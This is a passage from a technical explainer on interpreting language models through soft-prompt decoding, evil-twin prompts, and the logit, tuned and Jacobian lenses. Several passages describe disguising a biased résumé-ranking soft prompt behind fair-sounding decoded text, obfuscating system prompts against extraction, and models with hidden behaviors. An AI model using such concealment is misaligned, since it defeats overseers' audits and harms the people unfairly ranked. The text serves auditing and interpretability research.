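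These regions are a problem because the model can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, and every later layer can build on the differences between two vectors. If each of 36 layers enlarged a difference by 10 percent, it would be about 31 times as large at the end. Real layers don't amplify everything evenly, and training can search for the directions in which small movements change the output most. Longer prompts provide more directions to search. GPT-2 Large's vectors have 1,280 dimensions, so a prompt of 14 vectors has 17,920 adjustable numbers, while a prompt of four has 5,120. This fits the finding that short prompts are harder to disguise.

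Khashabi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to depth, citing theoretical work on how deeper networks can compute more complicated functions. Their comparison of model sizes is consistent with this but can't isolate depth, because the larger GPT-2 models also have more dimensions.

The same geometry causes trouble for methods that search for readable prompts by adjusting vectors. If a search scores the vectors for accuracy and their nearest tokens for readability, it can do well on both by finding vectors that solve the task but whose nearest tokens form fluent text about something else. PEZ avoids this problem because it scores the nearest tokens themselves for accuracy.

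### A harmless text for a harmful prompt

Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that supplies a soft prompt for ranking résumés by merit, but the prompt disadvantages a minority group, intentionally or not. To reassure customers, the company shows them the decoded text, which describes a fair ranking. A customer who repeats the decoding gets the same words, because they are the nearest tokens to the prompt's vectors. The customer may also test the prompt on a few résumés and notice nothing if none comes from a member of that group.

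Nobody built such a prompt in this study, whose tasks were all harmless, but the training method doesn't require a harmless task. A supplier could put biased rankings in $D$ and a fair-sounding description in the penalty, and the customer couldn't detect the bias from the decoded text.

A supplier might not need the penalty, because a trained vector's nearest token is often still the one it started from. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) found that this was true of 84 to 100 percent of the vectors in every model it examined, even when the vectors had changed a lot. One of these prompts, for mathematics, made a model more likely to write "But" or "Check" and to question a result before going on. If training starts from a harmless sentence, the trained prompt may still decode to that sentence.

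The closest test on a larger model comes from research on protecting trade secrets. Companies often control a chatbot's behavior with a hidden instruction called a *system prompt*, which users often manage to extract. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) replaced such instructions with soft prompts that would be unreadable if stolen. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and instructions such as "Reply with a pirate accent." They started each soft prompt from random tokens and trained it until the model's responses matched those it gave with the original instruction.

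The replacement worked well. On a set of questions, responses with the soft prompt scored 40 for word overlap with responses to the original instruction. Two batches of responses to the original instruction scored 37 against each other, and responses without the instruction scored 18. When Pape and colleagues decoded the soft prompts, by Euclidean distance and by cosine, the great majority of the tokens were still the random ones used to initialize them. Occasionally a word such as "summary" was related to the original instruction, but a reader who didn't know that instruction could hardly have picked it out.

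Pape and colleagues also tried to recover the instruction with full access to the model and the soft prompt. They trained the vectors further, with an added reward for fluent decoded text, but learned nothing new. They suspect this was because small changes to the vectors rarely produced new nearest tokens. They had more success searching over real tokens for a readable text with the same effect. The search found fragments such as "pirate accent" and "southern accent", but they were mixed with other words, which made it hard to tell which parts were genuine.

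So even a correct decoding of a supplier's prompt gives a customer no evidence that the prompt is safe. That evidence has to come from the prompt's behavior, and the résumé example shows that trying a handful of typical inputs is not enough. The section on testing a readout describes tests that would expose a wayward prompt.

### How far the result reaches

In these experiments, every soft prompt that worked while decoding to fluent, unrelated text came from a search designed to produce one, so the results don't show how often ordinary training does the same. Lester and colleagues found no coherent text in their prompts, so if a soft prompt does decode to a well-formed instruction, the text its training started from is worth checking.

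The search was also easier because its vectors started at the target text's embeddings. They already decoded to that text, so training only had to fit them to the task without moving them too far. A search from random vectors might have failed more often. The easy start hardly weakens the concealment scenario, since a dishonest supplier can choose the same starting point.

The starting text does affect the size of the gap. The prompts trained without the penalty also started on the target texts, so there may be better prompts that training didn't find from there. On AGNews, prompts trained without the penalty reached 88.1 percent when they started on unrelated texts and 91.8 percent when they started on true task descriptions. Compared with 91.8 percent, the disguised prompts' 87.3 percent is a relative loss of nearly 5 percent instead of 0.8. The prompts may also have differed in length,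 so the starting text may not explain the whole difference. Still, the published gaps probably underestimate $\Delta$.

The hypothesis is about every model, task and text, but it was tested on only 62 texts, five tasks and one family of models from 2019, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks have between two and six possible answers, so a prompt needs to convey relatively little to solve them. The prompts also did not always decode to exactly the target text, as the hypothesis requires, especially on TREC. The researchers report results only for dot-product decoding. Another measure might give a different text, although the penalty is based on Euclidean distance and so should also favor the target text under that measure.

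The trend across the four GPT-2 sizes suggests that soft prompts are easier to disguise in larger models, but it comes from a single task. Pape and colleagues show that a soft prompt can control the style of whole responses from an 8-billion-parameter model while the prompt's nearest tokens give almost no indication of that style. However, they started from random tokens and didn't try to make the prompt decode to a chosen, reassuring sentence. Together, the two results make it likely that someone could disguise a prompt this way in a larger, current model, but neither study demonstrates it.

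### Gibberish that works like a sentence

Conversely, a text can look meaningless but have nearly the same effect as an ordinary request. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) call such a text an *evil twin* of the request. Evil twins consist of real tokens, so they don't have to be decoded from vectors.

To measure how closely a prompt $p$ imitates the original $p^*$, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to a response $r$ under the two prompts:

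$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\big]$$

The average is over responses to the original prompt. Identical behavior gives zero, and larger values mean that the imitation makes those responses less likely. To find an evil twin, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 100 responses to the original prompt.
2. Start from arbitrary tokens, or from GPT-4's guess at a prompt that could have produced the responses.
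3. Use gradients to list promising replacement tokens for each position, and try out a sample of them.
4. Keep the replacement that makes the 100 responses most likely, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

For the request "Describe the star formation process.", the search produced "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Over a response of 100 tokens, a divergence of 4.4 would mean each token was about 4 percent less likely on average, and 16.3 would mean about 15 percent less likely. In tests on 100 requests with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, the prompts the search developed from GPT-4's guesses beat GPT-4's own suggestions 92 percent of the time.

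This doesn't mean that gibberish is inherently more accurate than readable text, since the search optimized the divergence directly, while GPT-4 guessed from the responses alone. For a question about the meaning of a quotation, GPT-4's readable guess scored 1.2, and the standard search left it unchanged. Two variants of the search, one favoring fluent text and one limited to common English tokens, reached 0.6 and 1.0. For the input "I started eating healthier.", even the best result was garbled and inaccurate, with a score of about 18.

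Many evil twins also work on models other than the one used to find them. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's evil twins to other chat models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original requests. It gave the top rating to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 from Vicuna. So the strings can't depend entirely on quirks of Vicuna's embeddings and must contain something that other models also respond to. In the star example, that plainly includes the word "stars".

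It is less clear how much of the gibberish matters. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word and found that this generally disturbed evil twins more than natural prompts, so the strange tokens seemed to matter too. *Evil twins are not that evil* instead tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements and found that 76 percent of the original tokens had at least one substitute that left the model's continuation unchanged. Some were *fillers*, which many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were *keywords*, whose few substitutes tended to have related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

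Natural prompts had similar properties. The same study removed tokens from ordinary passages for as long as the model's continuation stayed the same, and on average 61 percent of the tokens could be removed. The remaining text often looked like a telegram or an unstructured list of words. The grammar that human readers rely on may therefore contribute little to a particular output.

A reader who judges by fluency will mistakenly trust a disguised soft prompt and dismiss an evil twin. But an evil twin is still a poor explanation, because a person can learn little from it beyond its keywords. Matching outputs also don't imply that the model processes the two prompts in the same way. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimized prompts consist mostly of relatively rare nouns and punctuation marks, and that a small set of the model's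 internal activations clearly separates them from natural text.

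## Reading hidden states with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Unlike a soft prompt, which enters at the model's input, a hidden state is partway through the computation of a prediction. The model produces that prediction by applying $W_U$ after the last layer, and the logit lens applies the same step to hidden states from earlier layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who decoded every layer of GPT-2 this way in 2020. The predictions moved more or less steadily toward the model's final answer.

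### Stopping the model early

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so the final state $h_L$ is the state after layer $\ell$ plus whatever the remaining layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

The model's logits are $z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$, where "norm" is the final normalization. The logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Applying a softmax to $z_\ell$ gives a provisional prediction of the next token. At the word "Tower", the lens therefore shows candidates for the token after "Tower", which is easy to forget when they look like associations with the tower itself.

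In most current models, normalization divides the vector by its typical entry size (the root mean square, or rms) and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $g$:

$$\text{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 and other older models also subtract the average entry first.

At the last layer, the lens has to reproduce the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checked this for every prompt. The check is worth doing because some software returns the last hidden state already normalized, and normalizing it again distorts the readout.

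### What the lens leaves out

Suppose a model has two dimensions, two tokens and no normalization. The row of $W_U$ for "Rome" is $(1, 0)$ and the row for "Paris" is $(0, 1)$. If the state at some layer is $(2, 1)$, the logit lens gives "Rome" a logit of 2 and "Paris" a logit of 1. If the later layers then add $(-1, 2)$, the final state is $(1, 3)$ and the model answers "Paris". The lens favored "Rome" because it left out the later layers' contribution, which is exactly the difference between its logits and the final ones.

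Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, make this exact for real models. They expand parts of the model with jets, a generalization of the truncated Taylor series, and keep track of the remainder. The logit lens turns out to be the crudest case, which keeps only the constant term of an expansion around $h_\ell$:

$$z = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell) + W_U\big[\text{norm}(h_L) - \text{norm}(h_\ell)\big]$$

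The second term is everything the lens ignores. One can compute it for any text, and nothing guarantees that it is small.

An earlier version of the work, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), reports that keeping more terms of the expansion gave more meaningful tokens for GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model on which the plain lens works badly. However, the added terms use the final state $h_L$ as well as $h_\ell$, so some of the improvement may come from later layers. This makes the expansion less useful for finding out what $h_\ell$ contained.

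Dropping the later layers also assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, so that a direction that means "Paris" at the end already means "Paris" in the middle. *U-Space* (2026) describes the lens as approximating the remaining layers by the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, replaces the identity with an average linear effect. Shared coordinates are convenient in a transformer because each layer only adds to what is already there. They aren't required, though, since a layer can read information from one direction and write the result in another.

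Belrose and colleagues found some support for the picture of many small additions. They tested the effect of removing each layer on its own from Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. Removing the first layer was disastrous, but removing any other barely affected the model's predictions. The logit lens makes a much larger change, removing 22 layers at once when it is applied to layer 10 of a 32-layer model.

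### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens was first demonstrated on a model that happens to suit it. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even with a more generous version that keeps the model's last layer in place. The lens also did poorly on two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the *input* token, the word the model had just read, which a reader who doesn't know this could mistake for a prediction.

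Even readable output can be systematically skewed. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the logit lens and the model each gave every token over many positions, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages. It was about 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, so the lens underestimated the probability of tokens the model favors by a factor of some 16 to 32, in a geometric average. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

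A skew this large undermines a popular reading of the lens as a record of the model revising its prediction. If a token rises from layer to layer in nearly every text, its rise in one text is weak evidence about that text.

### The tuned lens

In the two-token example, suppose the later layers add $(-1, 2)$ for every text. The logit lens makes the same mistake every time, and adding the constant $(-1, 2)$ before decoding corrects it. If the early layer instead stores evidence for "Paris" in the first coordinate and evidence for "Rome" in the second, a matrix that swaps the coordinates would correct the mismatch.

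The tuned lens learns both corrections from data. For each layer it has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$z_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Such a combination of a matrix and a constant is an *affine map*. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the model, and start with $A_\ell$ as the identity, so that the tuned lens begins close to the logit lens.
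2. Run the model on ordinary text, keeping its hidden states and its final prediction at every position.
3. Adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's final prediction to the lens's prediction.

Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, which took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. They trained it to match the model's own output rather than the next word in the text, which keeps the lens from learning to predict text better than the model does.

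To see why the correction is necessary, the researchers also compared how hidden states vary across texts at different layers of Pythia 12B. Two unusually large coordinates appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. With those removed, the pattern of variation still changed gradually with depth. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighboring layers, but did worse on layers whose patterns were less similar.

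The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B. Its perplexity was lower at every layer in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, and it also gave usable predictions for BLOOM. The maps also still work after the model is trained further. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as a lens trained directly on Vicuna.

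The lens was built to predict the model's output, and lower perplexity means it does so better. These results don't show that the words faithfully describe the hidden state.

### Does the model use what the lens uses?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that most affect the tuned lens's output also affect the model's. They searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with that component's average over many texts. They then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the remaining layers.

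At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on information that the model ignores. However, the search for directions started from the lens, so it was not designed to find information that the model uses and the lens misses.

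A second experiment tested whether changing a hidden state shifts the lens's prediction and the model's prediction in the same way. In Pythia 160M, the researchers replaced the state's components along the lens's ten most important directions with those from another text. The resulting shifts agreed better in later layers than in earlier ones, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. A readout from an early layer therefore deserves less trust than one from a later layer, even with the tuned lens.

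These tests validate the lens on average over ordinary text, but not its top token for a particular prompt. Barez and colleagues class both lenses as correlational, since decoding a token doesn't test what role it plays in the computation.

Practical success doesn't settle whether the decoded words can be trusted, either. Belrose and colleagues used the layer-by-layer predictions to detect *prompt injection*, in which someone inserts an instruction into the input to hijack the model. On BoolQ, one detector separated attacked from normal inputs perfectly with the tuned lens, but scored only 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is guessing. However, a baseline that measured how unusual the middle-layer hidden states were, without decoding any words, was also perfect on BoolQ, and it did worse than the tuned lens on only one of nine tasks.

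### How a readout goes wrong

In early layers, the tokens often look random or merely fit the grammar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracked the probability of a particular word through a 28-layer model and found that it stayed near zero until layer 21, regardless of the prompt or what the model eventually wrote. The paper interprets this as the word not yet being active. The lens can't establish that, because a word stored in other coordinates would also score near zero.

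In the same experiment, some prompts told the model not to use the word. The word's probability climbed until about layer 25, then fell if the model obeyed and kept climbing if it disobeyed. Someone who looked only at layer 25 would find the forbidden word in runs that never produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* suggests that the instruction takes effect, or fails to, in layers 22 to 27, where the difference becomes visible. But the model could have processed the instruction earlier in a form that the lens doesn't show, and only an intervention on the earlier layers could rule that out.

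A token that later layers overwrite may even be a better answer than the final one. Belrose and colleagues gave three models worked examples with wrong answers and decoded their layers with the tuned lens. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The models probably had better answers that the bad examples later displaced. The tuned lens learned from ordinary text and so could have supplied the right answers itself, but earlier work had found the same pattern in other models with the logit lens, which has no training.

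A model can also use information in a state that doesn't make any token rank high. For example, a state that encodes a plural subject might slightly raise the logits of thousands of verb forms without putting any of them at the top. Later positions can also read from a state through attention, and the information they use may have nothing to do with the next word. Lincroft and colleagues warn users of their tool about this. In their Eiffel Tower example, which is a mild case, "Paris" ranked only third in the state that changed the model's answer to "Paris".

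Words that take several tokens can also be misread. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the top token at the last layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was looking for gender stereotypes, and "steward" could be either the start of "stewardess" or the complete word for a man in the same job. Because the lens scores one token at a time, its output doesn't show which. *Semantic Gravity Wells* tracks long words by their first token, which groups together all words that begin with it.

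### When the lens is ahead of the model

The tuned lens can show an answer that the model has not yet computed, because the map for each layer is trained to predict the model's final output. Suppose that at layer 10 a model has a separate direction for each country, and that it looks up the country's capital in layers 11 to 20. A suitable $A_{10}$ can send the direction for France to the direction for "Paris", and the direction for Italy to the direction for "Rome". The lens then prints "Paris" at layer 10, before the model has looked up the capital.

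The map can do this even when the answer depends on two things. If evidence of France raises the scores of "Paris" and "euro", and evidence of a question about capitals raises the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", then "Paris" gets both contributions and scores highest, even though the map only adds.

Training the tuned lens on the model's own output discourages it from giving answers that the model never reaches, but it can still learn to give the model's answers too early. The logit lens has no trained parameters of its own, so it can't learn this shortcut. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

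The tuned lens may show the answer at an earlier layer than the one where the model has computed it. If the lens shows the answer at layer 10, one could check by replacing the outputs of layers 11 to 20 with their averages over other texts. If the model then no longer gives the answer while the lens at layer 10 still shows it, the model needed those later layers, and the lens showed the answer before the model had computed it.

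### Vectors that are not hidden states

People often apply a lens to other vectors of the same size, such as a single layer's contribution, a steering vector or an optimized vector. The lens still returns tokens, but normalization can badly distort their scores.

For example, two hidden states might be $(100, 3, 4)$ and $(100, 3, 1)$, where the large first entry is common to all texts. Their difference is $(0, 0, 3)$. Normalizing the first state divides this difference of 3 by about 58, because the large entry dominates the rms, and leaves 0.05. Normalizing the difference vector by itself divides the 3 by only 1.7, which gives 1.7, about 33 times as much. A softmax then turns these inflated scores into probabilities that look confident but are best ignored. Doubling or halving the vector would not change them, although it would matter a great deal in steering.

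*Direct logit attribution* applies $W_U$ to the output of a single layer to see what that layer contributes to the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) justifies this by saying that the final logits are a linear function of the summed layer outputs. That is true only if the divisor in the final normalization stays fixed, so every layer's contribution should be divided by the rms of the full final state.

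For a steering vector $v$, it helps to ask what changes when one adds it to a state $h$. Without normalization, the answer is exact:

$$W_U(h + v) - W_U h = W_U v$$

So $W_U v$ shows which tokens $v$ promotes directly, assuming that later layers do nothing in response. If the model has learned gains, they belong in the calculation too, because they can change the ranking. With $v = (2, 1)$ and the rows for "Rome" and "Paris" from before, "Rome" wins by 2 to 1. Gains of $(0.5, 2)$ turn this into a win for "Paris", also by 2 to 1. (Some software merges the gains into $W_U$ beforehand, and then there is nothing to add.)

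The tuned lens needs a different adjustment, which is to pass a difference vector $v$ through $A_\ell$ alone and leave out the constant $b_\ell$. That constant represents what later layers typically add to a whole hidden state, and it cancels when we subtract the prediction for $h$ from the prediction for $h + v$. If $b_\ell$ is left in, the decoded words may reflect the constant rather than $v$.

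Belrose and colleagues found evidence that a coherent list of tokens can be misleading. They decoded vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model and scored each list by how similar its top tokens were in meaning, using a separate set of word embeddings. Real vectors scored between 0.07 and 0.12 with the logit lens, while random vectors scored between 0.12 and 0.15 with the tuned lens. Random vectors therefore looked as coherent under the tuned lens as the best real vectors did under the logit lens. Most of the real vectors they plotted were no more coherent than random ones, though a minority scored high. In larger models, both lenses seemed to do poorly.

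An optimized vector may also be unlike anything the lens was trained on. The maps of a tuned lens are learned from hidden states on ordinary text, and in directions where those states hardly vary, the data barely constrain $A_\ell$. Gradient descent can use those directions. A soft prompt must pass through some layers before a lens applies, and the hidden states it produces can be just as unusual, as the conciseness prompt described earlier shows.

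A good control is a second vector that should contain the words one is looking for. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the logit lens to difference vectors from models with hidden behaviors. For each behavior, it read a neutral vector and a task vector that had to contain information about the behavior by construction. For a model whose hidden behavior involved poison and fish, the task vector had ten poison or fish words among its top 100 tokens, while the neutral vector showed only generic assistant vocabulary. Because the lens found these words in the task vector, their absence from the neutral vector is evidence that the neutral vector doesn't push directly toward them. The neutral vector could still contain some trace of the behavior.

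Printing the lowest-ranked tokens is also useful, because subtracting a vector promotes the tokens that adding it suppresses. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens for its directions, though it uses the Jacobian lens.

### Reading a "critique vector"

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to interpret a steering vector. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning that models write out before answering. The models often carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer. Three DeepSeek-R1 models did this 55 to 78 percent of the time on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

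The researchers paired runs that contained a mistake with runs that didn't, all ending in the correct answer. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the final answer and subtracted one average from the other. They call the result a *critique vector* and multiplied it by $W_U$. Their formula includes no normalization.

| Model | Layer they decoded | Highest-ranked tokens | Layer they steered |
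|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | "wrongly", "Nope", Chinese for "and also", "really" | 21 |
| R1-32B | 57 | "Wait", Chinese for "but actually", Chinese for "but", "however" | 44 |

The lists are suggestive because words of disagreement appear in two model families and two languages. Similar words also appear in neighboring layers, but this adds little evidence because neighboring states consist mostly of the same accumulated material. The scores are also close together. For Qwen3-4B, they fall only from 1.78 for the first token to 1.56 for the tenth, and the ninth token is a word fragment, "oque". A list for random vectors of the same length would show how unusual these scores are.

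On problems with an inserted mistake, adding the steering vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50. But the published token lists are for vectors from different layers. The researchers chose steering layers where the effect was strong. It was greatest in the middle of the models and minimal in the late layers, where the vectors with token lists come from. The middle and late vectors may well be related, but we can't tell from a token list at layer 29 how a vector works at layer 21, with many more layers still to process it.

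It is also unclear what the disagreement is about. The two groups of runs differ both in whether the model made a mistake and in whether it corrected one. A vector that represented only a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer might also promote "but actually". Phan and colleagues tested this with a classifier trained on the same two groups. It labeled nearly all new recovered runs as recovered, but it also gave that label to 64 to 68 percent of the runs in which the model had failed to recover. They consider the rate for unrecovered runs close to chance, but it is noticeably above 50 percent, which suggests that the contrast between the groups partly reflects the mistake as well as the recovery. A separate classifier could tell recovered from unrecovered runs when both contained a mistake, so the states contain information about recovery.

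To test whether the words alone would have the same effect, the researchers steered with the input embedding of "wrong" at the same layers. The effects were small and inconsistent, and on one benchmark R1-32B improved more when they subtracted the embedding than when they added it. This shows that the critique vector isn't just that embedding. But it is a weak test of the token list, because an input embedding may mean little in the coordinates of a middle layer. The researchers also applied both vectors at a strength of 1, so if the embedding is shorter than the critique vector, that alone would reduce its effect.

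Another of their experiments offers a better comparison. They added the word "Wait" each time the model tried to stop reasoning. "Wait" is the top token for R1-32B, and adding it reliably improved accuracy in all the models. Steering improved accuracy further, however many times they had added the word. So the vector seems to do more than contribute one extra "Wait", although steering may also have led the models to write the word more often themselves. Counting how often "Wait" appears in the steered and unsteered reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

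## The Jacobian lens and the tests of what it shows

The Jacobian lens replaces the layers that follow a hidden state with their average linear effect, whereas the logit lens leaves those layers out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also changed hidden states along the directions that the lens associates with words and measured the effect on the output. Most of their results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

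### From a small change to a list of words

A *Jacobian* is a matrix of slopes. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state changes as coordinate $j$ of an earlier state increases. Multiplying a small change in the earlier state by this matrix gives approximately the resulting change at the end. Gurnee and colleagues construct and use the lens as follows:

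1. Run the model on a text of 128 tokens and choose a layer $\ell$.
2. For each position $t$, compute the Jacobians from the state $h_{\ell,t}$ to the final states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$, which $t$ can influence through attention.
3. Average these matrices over $t$, over $t'$ and over 1,000 texts similar to the model's training data.
4. To read a hidden state, multiply it by the average matrix $J_\ell$, then apply the final normalization and $W_U$.

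In symbols:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \geq t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

(For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers actually stop one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readout noisier.)

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The two lenses give nearly the same results close to the output, where few layers remain. At earlier layers, $J_\ell$ corrects for changes of coordinates between layers. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the *lens vector* of one token, the direction at layer $\ell$ that on average most increases that token's score.

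The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from the use of a concept in one text. Suppose that a direction in the hidden state represents France, and that a small push along it changes the scores of four words like this:

| Text | "France" | "Paris" | "French" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About capitals | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| About languages | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| About currencies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
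| Average | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In each text, the push promotes some other word more than "France". Only "France" gains in all three, so it has the highest average. The lens would label this direction "France", which is a sensible name, although in the text about capitals it mainly promotes "Paris". A Jacobian lens readout therefore describes what a vector tends to make the model say, now or later, across many texts, and the vector's effect in any one text can differ.

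### Swapping an unspoken word

When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" lens vectors the hidden states contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

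In a larger test, they asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They replaced the lens vector of the chosen item with that of another item in the same category, picking only replacements outside the model's ten most likely outputs. After the swap, the new item was among the five most likely outputs in 88 percent of trials.

This confirms that lens vectors have the effect they were computed to have, but not that the model's own representation of a concept has its effects through them, since other directions might work just as well. So the researchers also obtained concept vectors without the lens. They took the hidden state just before the model's response to "Tell me about" a concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated each concept vector by a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. The *J-space*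 is the set of all such sums of a few lens vectors, so this approximation is the part of the concept vector inside the J-space. They repeated the swaps with this part and with the remainder.

A second experiment did the same for 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider. Here the vectors came from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. A swap counted as a success if the new answer became the model's top output.

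| What the researchers swapped | Item the model thought of | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with lens amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the relevant lens vectors at their original amounts in every layer, so later layers could not rebuild the concept inside the J-space. The remainder then had almost no effect.

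The part inside the J-space typically makes up only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance in the first experiment, and 10 to 15 percent in the second. Variance is proportional to squared length, so a part with 6.5 percent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the remainder is about 97 percent as long. In the first experiment, the researchers scaled both parts to the same length before swapping them. The result of 59 against 5 percent shows that the J-space part influences the model's report much more than a remainder of the same length. In an unaltered vector, the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part, and the experiment doesn't compare the two at their natural lengths.

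In ordinary hidden states too, the J-space part accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in the layers Gurnee and colleagues measured. A word list from the lens can therefore capture what the model is ready to say or reason about while leaving out at least 90 percent of the variance. Much of the rest seems to concern grammar and other low-level processing, which few people would look for in a word list.

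Swaps also often fail. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answers for China. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the original word had been weak in the readout, and swaps of number words failed most often. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that no single token's lens vector matches.

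On successful trials, swapping the unspoken concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8". This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer. If the "spider" vector simply contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

### Words without effect, and effects without words

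A word can be in the readout without affecting what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model different tasks on Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for every task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations, the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

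The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke new lines at about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. Swapping the lens vectors of counts in the forties with those of counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The researchers call processing "automatic" when it doesn't depend on the J-space, but say they can't predict which tasks will be automatic.

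*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case where the effect of replacing a model's hidden states came entirely from the part outside the J-space. Replacing the full states in a band of layers lowered the model's acceptance rate in a task from 46.7 percent to zero. Replacing only the part inside the J-space left the rate between 45 and 46.7 percent, while replacing only the remainder lowered it to zero. This held whether the J-space part used 5 lens vectors or 200. The readout included "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which could easily be mistaken for the reason the model stopped accepting.

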